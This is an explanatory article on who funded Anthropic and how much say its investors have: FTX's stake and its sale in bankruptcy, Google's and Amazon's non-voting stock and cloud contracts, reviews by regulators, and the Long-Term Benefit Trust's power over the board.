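# Anthropic's early funders and investors and their influence on its leadership

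## Who first funded Anthropic, and what became of FTX's stake?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes the Claude family of AI models, describes its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Between its founding in early 2021 and that listing, it relied largely on investors' money. Its first funders were a handful of wealthy people, several of whom feared that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested next, followed later by Google, Amazon and large investment funds. The size of a funder's stake does not show how much it has influenced the company's leaders, because some shares carry no votes and some investors hold too few votes to matter. A supplier of something the company needs, such as computing power,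 can also have influence without owning any shares.

The founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had been vice president of research and his sister Daniela vice president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and most of the staff had left their previous jobs between December 2020 and January 2021. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to build safe AI. By 2021 Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in it, supplied its supercomputer and obtained an exclusive licence to its technology, and AI Business called it "something of a Microsoft vassal". The Amodeis and their colleagues had therefore seen firsthand how important a funder can become to an AI laboratory.

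### How a start-up sells its stock

A young company with little revenue usually funds itself by selling new shares to investors in rounds. The first large round is called Series A, the next Series B, and so on. Suppose a company has 80 million shares and issues 20 million more to an investor for $20 million. The investor now owns 20% of the company, which is valued at $100 million, or $1 a share. If the company later issues another 25 million shares to someone else, the investor still has 20 million shares but owns only 16%. This is called dilution, and most of the confusion about the size of FTX's stake comes from overlooking it. Investors in these rounds normally receive preferred stock, which is paid out before the common stock of founders and employees if the company fails or is acquired.

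Holders of voting stock elect directors and approve or reject mergers. Holders of non-voting stock have the same claim on the company's value but can vote on such matters only where the law requires it. Anthropic now has both kinds. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with none, held mainly by "strategic business partners". An investor can also lend the company money through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms, often at the next funding round. Until the loan converts, the lender is a creditor and has no stockholder's vote.

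Investors can influence a company's leadership through its board of directors as well as through votes at stockholder meetings. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and each director has a vote. A board observer may attend meetings and hear the same reports but has no vote, so an observer's seat gives an investor information and access.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company manage it for its stockholders' benefit, but Anthropic's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the public purpose in its charter. This lets directors legally put safety ahead of profit in a given case, but does little to make them do so. AI Business noted in 2021 that such a company in Delaware has to report to its stockholders every other year on the public benefit,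 and nobody audits or certifies the result. Anthropic later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of the board.

### The Series A, May 2021

On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, which means that he negotiated the terms that the other investors accepted. The company also named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt as participants, along with unnamed "others".

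Several of these funders were well known to people who followed the debate on AI risk. Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and had helped to found and fund two organisations that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna were the main funders of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was a grantmaking foundation concerned with long-term risks from new technology. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with wide interests in technology and national security, fits this pattern less well. There is less to report about McClave, whom AI Business connected with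 a firm called Infotech.

None of the five investors Anthropic named was a venture capital firm, which was unusual for a first round of this size, since venture firms lead most Series A rounds. Venture firms invest money that belongs to pension funds, universities and other clients, and have to return it within a fixed period. The lead firm also commonly asks for a board seat. People who invest their own fortunes can wait longer for a return, or do without one, which presumably suited a company with no product. But someone who buys shares out of concern about AI risk may care far more than a venture firm does about which models the company builds and how fast.

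Dario Amodei said in the announcement that the company was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission" and expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term. Companies routinely express such enthusiasm in press releases, so the quotation is weak evidence about anyone's influence. The remark about research is more informative, because Amodei was publicly telling investors not to expect revenue soon.

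### The Series B and FTX's $500 million

In April 2022, eleven months after its Series A, Anthropic announced a much larger Series B of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried had founded before FTX, also invested, as did Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Of the Series A investors, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but the announcement does not list Moskovitz or Schmidt. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and planned to spend the money on large-scale computing infrastructure for experiments on the safety of its models.

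Bankman-Fried's companies provided about $500 million, which was 86% of the Series B and 71% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

Accounts of the purchase disagree on its date and size. A report by the crypto news outlet The Block, on the motion that FTX's administrators filed in bankruptcy court in February 2024, dates the investment to October 2021, half a year before Anthropic announced the Series B. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an automated summary of an article in the crypto publication Decrypt, reports that an entity linked to Alameda committed the $500 million in October 2021 and that the money converted into preferred shares in the 2022 Series B, which explains the difference in dates. The arrangement therefore worked much like a convertible note, whatever the contract's exact form. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese business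 article whose title means "the most regrettable investment in history", gives the exact number of shares as 44,539,240, or about $11.23 a share.

FTX's stake was about 13.56% of Anthropic at the time of purchase, according to Huxiu, and Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, relays a figure of 13.5% from *The New York Times*. According to the February 2024 motion, the stake had fallen to 7.84% by then, after Anthropic had sold much more stock to other investors. Most reports from 2024 give the stake as 8%, and some, such as one from the crypto outlet Unchained, mistakenly say Bankman-Fried bought 8% for $500 million. That would have valued Anthropic at about $6.3 billion, but paying $500 million for 13.56% valued it at about $3.7 billion.

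The *Times* interviewed Bankman-Fried in prison in November 2026, and according to Grigera Naón's summary of its article, his interest in Anthropic came partly from a connection to Dario Amodei. The two moved in the same circles and shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI. Huxiu links both men to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to dangers such as pandemics and uncontrolled AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also prominent funders in the effective altruism movement, so the Series B drew a much larger sum from much the same social world as the Series A. Grigera Naón also notes that Bankman-Fried was giving money to politicians in Washington at the time to gain influence there. This is a reason to be cautious about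 any account of purely philanthropic motives, but it isn't evidence that he demanded anything of Anthropic.

In October 2023, prosecutors asked the court to keep Bankman-Fried's lawyers from bringing up the value of the Anthropic shares at trial. They argued, according to Unchained, that the money for the shares had come from FTX's customers and that a later gain was irrelevant to the charges. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

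The rights attached to the shares are less clear. They were preferred stock, which is paid out before common stock but may or may not carry votes. As an upper limit, if every Anthropic share had carried one vote in 2022, FTX would have held between a seventh and an eighth of the votes, enough to get a serious hearing but far short of control. Bankman-Fried also had little time to use whatever rights came with the stock, because FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after Anthropic announced the round.

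### The bankruptcy sale

FTX's collapse began with a run on deposits, which exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customers' accounts. FTX and its affiliates filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US on November 11 and 14, 2022, and new managers under John Ray III took over to turn assets into cash for creditors. One of the affiliates, Alameda's venture investment arm, Alameda Research Ventures, held the Anthropic shares and was later renamed Clifton Bay Investments. The bankruptcy put the largest outside stake from Anthropic's first two funding rounds under the control of administrators whose interest in the company was its resale value.

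They waited more than a year. By February 2024 the shares were the most significant asset FTX had yet to sell, according to The Block, and the administrators asked the court for permission to sell them, by auction or privately. They also asked for a quick decision, arguing that prices of AI companies could swing and that they might have little time to sell while demand was high. Judge John Dorsey gave permission that month, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

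Clifton Bay Investments (2024) sold about two-thirds of the stake under a March 2024 agreement. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports from court documents that 24 buyers would pay $884 million for 29.5 million shares, or almost exactly $30 a share. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company with ties to the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, bought 16.6 million shares for about $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street, where both Bankman-Fried and Ellison had once worked, bought 3.3 million for about $100 million, and its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, personally invested $20 million. Funds managed by Fidelity bought about 1.5 million shares, for $50 million according to The Block or $44 million according to Unchained. The lower figure fits better with a price of $30 a share. The Ford Foundation and the venture firm HOF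 Capital were among the smaller buyers.

FTX had sold the rest of its stake by June 2024. Bitcoinist reports that it sold about 15 million shares, again at $30 each, for more than $452 million. The venture capital firm G Squared was the largest buyer, with 4.5 million shares. The two sales together brought in $1.336 billion, or 2.67 times what Alameda had paid.

They also broke up the stake. ATIC, by far the largest buyer, bought a little under 3% of Anthropic, and Jane Street bought about 0.6%. No buyer in either sale acquired the full 7.84%, so none gained all the influence that a single holder of that stake might have had with Anthropic's management.

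Anthropic had some say in who these buyers were, but it is hard to tell whether it had a right to one. On March 22, 2024, CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money and that its executives had cited national security. The Block relayed this as Anthropic's decision, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* went further and called it a block. But in its report on the sale itself, The Block attributed the exclusion to FTX, again citing CNBC. The CNBC passage it quotes supports attributing the exclusion to Anthropic's executives instead. They can't have objected to Gulf states in general, since more than half of the first sale went to Abu Dhabi.

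A contractual veto is one possible explanation for Anthropic's influence over its investors in this episode. Private companies often keep a right to approve transfers of their stock. In May 2026, Anthropic declined to comment to Axios on whether it restricts sales of preferred stock or approves transfers (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026). Axios adds that under Delaware law, a restriction imposed after an investor has acquired shares needs that investor's assent, so a veto over FTX's sale would have had to be in the original terms or have had FTX's agreement. But Anthropic may not have needed a veto. FTX had told the court that it planned to work with the company on the sale, and few institutions would spend $100 million on shares in a private business against the wishes of its management.

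### What the stake would have been worth

Two and a half years later, the sale looked to have cost FTX's creditors a great deal of money. Anthropic (2026) priced its listing at $83 a share on November 18, 2026. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17. The gain that the creditors missed was about ten times the rise from $30 to $97 a share, which is a little over threefold, because a share in 2026 is a much smaller piece of the company than a share in 2024 was.

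Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, records a sale in May 2026 at $589.01 a share, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion. By November the company was worth more but its shares cost $83, so it must have split its stock, replacing each share with several at a proportionally lower price. Basis Desk values the former FTX stake at $43.28 billion at the first day's close, which is consistent with each of the stake's 44.54 million old shares becoming ten new ones.

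Percentages avoid the problem because a split doesn't change them. The table follows FTX's original shares as if one owner had held them throughout. The last row uses $78 a share, the top of the range Anthropic proposed before the listing. According to Grigera Naón, that price valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion.

| Date | Part of Anthropic | Value of the block | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
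| Purchase, 2021–22 | 13.56% | $0.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Bankruptcy sales, 2024 | 7.84% | $1.34 billion | $17 billion |
| Proposed listing price, November 2026 | about 2.5% | $34.7 billion | $1.4 trillion |

Anthropic's value rose about 82-fold between the second row and the third, but the block's value would have risen only 26-fold, because new stock for later investors and employees would have shrunk it from 7.84% of the company to about 2.5%. The 2.5% figure depends on how one counts the shares. Cameron puts Anthropic's value at the first day's close at only $1.27 trillion, which would make the block 3.4% of the company. The 2.5% figure is more likely right, because Forge Global's numbers for May imply 2.7%, and the listing then added 956 million new shares.

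Some of the reporting on who gained from this is wrong. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street spent the whole $1.34 billion, and the article's headline refers to a $35 billion windfall. Jane Street bought about $100 million of the shares in the first sale. If the firm kept them all, they were worth about $3.2 billion at the first day's close.

Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, a complaint that is easy to make with hindsight. They were managing an estate that owed money to defrauded customers, and keeping the stake would have risked those customers' repayment on a single start-up. It would also have given the estate little power over Anthropic. An owner who had kept the entire stake until the listing would have about 2.5% of the company and a smaller share of the general stockholder vote, because a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders now holds 50.1% of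 that vote.

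## What did Google and Amazon get for their billions?

Google became a shareholder in Anthropic at about the time FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its first investment became public in February 2023, and the *Financial Times* put it at about $300 million for roughly a tenth of the company. Anthropic announced in the same week that Google Cloud was its preferred supplier of computing power. Amazon also became an investor and supplier that September. Google and Amazon also sell their own AI models, Gemini and Nova, which compete with Claude.

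### What each company has paid

Announcements of these deals usually give the maximum an investor might put in, and the cash arrives later in installments. In October 2023, for example, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion but paid only $500 million upfront. It added more than $1 billion in early 2025. According to court filings reported by *The New York Times* that March, Google had by then invested more than $3 billion and was due to lend another $750 million in September through a convertible note.

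The sums grew about tenfold in 2026. In April, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion conditional on Anthropic reaching certain milestones (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the conditional money still available just before the listing at $20 billion, which implies that Google had already paid the other $10 billion.

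Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting stock at the listing price. It used the whole option, buying 120,481,927 shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus. Anthropic received $10 billion in cash, but the purchase counted against money Google had already promised, so the conditional money still on offer fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

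Amazon first invested in Anthropic through loans, putting $8 billion into convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Amazon's quarterly report. In April 2026 it bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock and promised to invest up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. It invested $5 billion of that in preferred stock in the Series H round that Anthropic announced in May, leaving up to $15 billion still to come.

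| Date | Investor | Cash paid | Conditional money left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2025 | Google | more than $3 billion | not public |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| April to November 2026 | Google | $10 billion (implied) | $20 billion |
| November 2026, at the listing | Google | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2023 to 2025 | Amazon | $8 billion | none |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion | $20 billion |
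| Second quarter of 2026, Series H | Amazon | $5 billion | $15 billion |

Google has paid about $33 billion in all and Amazon about $18 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price of $83 a share, Google's stock was worth about $147 billion and Amazon's about $161 billion. Amazon's return was so high because its notes fixed its share price years ago. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 a share for the 2023 notes and $5.05 for the 2024 notes. The listing price was about 40 times the 2023 price and 16 times the 2024 price.

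### Votes, board seats and ownership ceilings

According to the 2025 court filings, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and was contractually limited to 15%. It had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Amazon said in 2024 that it also had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic.

The listing left both companies without votes. Shortly beforehand, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The final prospectus puts the stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, because Anthropic sold more shares than planned and Google's $10 billion bought fewer at the higher price. By the time the sale closed on November 20, the banks running it had also exercised an option on 147 million extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). That dilutes Amazon to about 14.5% and Google to about 13.3%.

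All of this stock is non-voting. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it generally converts to voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A pension fund that bought Google's shares would get one vote per share, but Google can't gain votes by holding them longer. Even a buyer of all of Google's and Amazon's shares would have fewer votes than the co-founders' company, the Founder LLC.

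Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. Amazon can still hold 14.6% because the cap applies to converting its notes into shares, which it can do only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Before the listing, Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, enough for 1.84 billion shares. At the listing, it converted enough for 293 million shares. The remainder became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic has to repay in cash whatever is left at maturity.

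The cap must also be based on a broader count of Anthropic's shares than the 14.6% figure. Amazon's preferred stock alone converted into about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of the 13.2 billion outstanding after the listing. On that count, Amazon would already have been over the cap and could not have converted any notes. If its total of 1.94 billion shares brought it exactly to 12%, the broader count is about 16.1 billion, which presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

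The 12% cap slows Amazon's move from lender to owner but doesn't limit its total claim. Converting everything would give Amazon 23.6% of the company. The cap also protects Anthropic only weakly, since Amazon could have waived it for the listing but, according to the prospectus, "elected not to".

Google's shareholding is capped at 14.99%, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Like Amazon's, the cap limits how many shares Google can hold but not how much it can invest. If the $10 billion purchase had taken Google over the cap, it would have received a note for the excess. Cape Fear Advisors also point out that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting securities, so its two largest corporate investors, which hold non-voting stock, fall outside the sections where a reader would normally look for them.

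### The computing contracts

Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power to train and run its models, and it buys much of this from Google and Amazon. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, so it bears the risk that demand for Claude disappoints. But Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. The suppliers therefore bear the risk that their data centres are late.

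Anthropic has promised to spend about six dollars with Amazon for every dollar Amazon has invested, and a little under four with Google for every dollar Google has invested. The two companies will spend much of that money on chips, buildings and electricity, so it isn't all profit, but these commitments explain why a cloud company might accept stock without votes.

The two contracts average about $27.5 billion a year. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, 55% of which went to computing and infrastructure. A year earlier they had cost twice the company's revenue, so that share is falling fast as sales grow. The contracts matter much less to the suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that the yearly value of Google's contract is about 4% of its parent Alphabet's revenue, and that Amazon's is 1.5% of Amazon's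 revenue.

Many of Anthropic's customers also buy Claude through Google and Amazon. A business can use its existing account with either company, or with Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% between January and September 2026. They also let the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and terms, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg.

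### How a funding milestone works

The conditional money gives the investors another kind of leverage. In an invented example, an investor promises a start-up $10 billion in two equal parts, one when its yearly revenue reaches $50 billion and the other at $80 billion. Once revenue passes $50 billion, the start-up can ask for the first $5 billion, and the investor must provide it in exchange for notes or stock. If revenue stalls at $70 billion, the start-up doesn't get the second $5 billion. This gives its managers another reason to want faster growth, even though the investor has made no demand and cast no vote.

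According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and the units in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. The terms are clearer in a similar contract with the chipmaker AMD, which agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD bought $2.5 billion at the listing, and that purchase counts in full toward the $5 billion, so the first $2.5 billion worth of milestones will bring in no new money.

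A revenue target could matter for safety. If Anthropic's leaders held back a model they thought dangerous, they would lose its sales and might also miss a target that released billions of dollars. That pressure was probably strongest in the spring of 2026. The listing and the accompanying private sale brought in about $117 billion after fees, by the company's estimate, compared with $25 billion of conditional money still to come from Google and Amazon together, so Anthropic can now afford to miss a milestone.

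### What the regulators concluded

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at both partnerships in 2024 and cleared them on different grounds. In September it decided that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's because the partnership met neither threshold for a merger investigation. Anthropic's turnover in the UK did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together had less than a 25% share of supply there. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had any influence over Anthropic.

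In Google's case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that the company had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that counts as a merger in UK law. The test covers more than votes, so a large supplier or lender can have material influence if a company depends on it enough. This makes the Google decision the best official evidence for Anthropic's independence. But at the time of the decision, Google had invested less than a tenth of what it has now, and the $121.3 billion contract was well over a year away.

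The US Federal Trade Commission studied Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon, along with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Its January 2025 staff report found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue and, in some deals, rights to be consulted or a degree of control and exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for a developer to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law. Because the report discusses the three partnerships together, some of its findings may not apply to Anthropic.

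The Justice Department went furthest, asking a court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. A judge had already ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told the court in a statement that a forced break with Google would harm the company. Anthropic argued that a hurried sale could lower its value and make it harder to raise money, and that its larger competitors, including Google, would benefit. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and proposed instead that Google notify the government before making future investments in AI companies.

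Brown, a co-founder, told a federal court that Anthropic would suffer if it lost a shareholder that could not vote and had invested only a little over $3 billion. He had an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor and may have overstated the damage, but his statement suggests that an investor without votes may still have influence.

### Does buying from its owners weaken Anthropic's independence?

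Anthropic's defenders can point out that Google and Amazon own 28% of the company but, under the terms of their investments, cannot use any of that stake to elect a director or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has also avoided relying on a single supplier, as OpenAI once relied on Microsoft. It buys from Google and Amazon, which compete with each other, and has large contracts with Microsoft and Broadcom. The suppliers would also have a great deal to lose if they withheld chips to get their way. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

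The counterargument is that a supplier can have influence without threatening anyone, because it decides who gets chips first when they are scarce. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the cloud companies may favour their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", and may use what they learn about its operations to compete with it. It describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry as its chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Companies list risks broadly in prospectuses because investors may sue over an omission, so the warnings are poor evidence that any of this has happened. Zinner similarly argues that the suppliers' contractual rights over deliveries, financing and unpaid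 rent don't show that a supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

The dependence argument seems right about bargaining power but much weaker about control. Having several suppliers helps Anthropic least when they are all short of chips, and a minimum payment that runs to 2033 or 2036 is hard to escape if relations worsen. But the decisions most exposed to this leverage are commercial, such as which chips Anthropic uses, where it sells Claude and how quickly it grows. Growth is where a supplier's interests could conflict with the safety mission, because Anthropic must keep selling enough to pay for capacity it ordered years in advance. About $70.7 billion of its commitments to all its suppliers and others falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

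## Who can outvote or remove Anthropic's leaders?

No group of investors can outvote Anthropic's leaders. Google and Amazon, which own about 28% of the company, hold only non-voting stock, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote through the Founder LLC. But the founders do not control the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive.

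### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft its terms as the company's outside lawyers, explain the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law allows, so its trustees pursue a stated aim rather than holding property for beneficiaries, as in an ordinary trust. They must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. Their duty therefore resembles the directors' own in that it requires them to balance safety against profit rather than put safety first.

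The trust's power comes from a special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors but gives it no claim on the company's value. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised money. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation set the final step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, so the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, two and a half years before the fixed date. The board has since grown to seven seats, and four of them belong to the trust.

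The trustees were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October.

The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic chose the first ones, and the sitting trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources, though the company may sometimes refuse, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*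 reports that the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares, and that they often attend board meetings (Weinberg and Pau, 2026).

Anthropic's trust had four trustees in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who joined that month. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees who might later work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if they own no stock, though nothing suggests that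 Cuéllar did the company any favours as a trustee.

### Who sits on the board, and could it dismiss Amodei?

The table shows the board in early October 2026, as described by loops.

| Director | Who elected them |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred stock |
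| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust (inferred) |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust |

Razavi held the only board seat that belonged to investors as a group. Under earlier versions of the charter, decisions on a confidential list needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, so a bare majority could not make them over the investors' objection. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule. The listing then ended the preferred stockholders' separate seat. The Class A and Class F stockholders now together elect three directors: the two Amodeis and a third whom Anthropic had not yet named in September, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters article. Since the Founder LLC has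 50.1% of that vote, it can choose all three.

If all four of the trust's board seats were filled, its directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. If one were empty, the vote could tie at three to three. The September charter lets the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably would have one in a vote on his own job, but the motion would still need a fourth supporter. Even if he were dismissed, he would stay on the board, because the founders elect his seat. He would probably also keep his say in the Founder LLC. A founder can lose that say by quitting, selling too many shares or being dismissed "for cause".

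The legal power to dismiss a leader may not be enough to remove one, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. It fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but took him back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares Anthropic's situation with this episode. Google and Amazon would have no vote if Anthropic's board tried to fire its chief executive, but OpenAI's investors put pressure on its board without one.

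### Could investors undo the trust?

According to the lawyers' account of the trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this exception a "failsafe" that protected stockholders, but it worried some readers. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic said how large the supermajority had to be.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that this might make the trust powerless. Google and Amazon might own enough stock to reach the threshold easily. Trustees might also avoid annoying stockholders who could abolish their powers, even if the stockholders never did so. Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as a bad sign, because he thought Anthropic had little reason to withhold the percentage unless it was embarrassing.

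Stein-Perlman then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could meet them by winning either separate votes among three groups or a very large majority of all the voting stock.

| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | a majority | 75% |
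| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | a majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: all other voting preferred stock | a majority | 75% |
| Or one combined vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |

Amending the charter to weaken the trust also required approval from 75% of the board, which means four directors on a five-member board. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree.

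These terms resolve much of the original worry. Non-voting preferred stock did not count, so Google and Amazon could not have used it to vote the trust away, however much they owned. The terms also gave unusual protection to the buyers of the Series A, the round led by Jaan Tallinn. Later investors could not win the separate votes without the holders of half the Series A stock, and several Series A holders had invested because they feared what advanced AI might do. The combined vote could succeed without them, but only with the support of nearly everyone else.

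Outsiders still could not tell which investors would have been needed to reach the required percentages, or even whether it would have taken three or thirty. Anthropic sold both voting and non-voting shares in its Series C round, and no public record showed which investors held which kind. Stein-Perlman tried and failed to work it out, but tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable.

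The lawyers also mentioned that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for breaking the rules, so somebody else needs the right to do so. This right is probably no cause for alarm, since it should matter only if the trustees break the rules.

By 2026 stockholders appeared to have lost the power to override the trust. loops found no such power in the September charter, which required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's own consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar clause in 2024 and could not reconcile it with the rule on amendments, so the change may be smaller than it appears. The 2024 formula could not have remained intact after the listing anyway, because it relied on votes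 by holders of preferred stock, which became common stock.

loops suspected that the trust agreement, then still secret, contained some way for stockholders to dissolve the trust. Anthropic published that agreement on October 26, along with the founders' agreement, among the exhibits that Rijo catalogued. Critics had been asking for it for more than two years.

### Five kinds of share

The listing replaced the old arrangement with five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to give somebody a vote.

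| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | The Founder LLC | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
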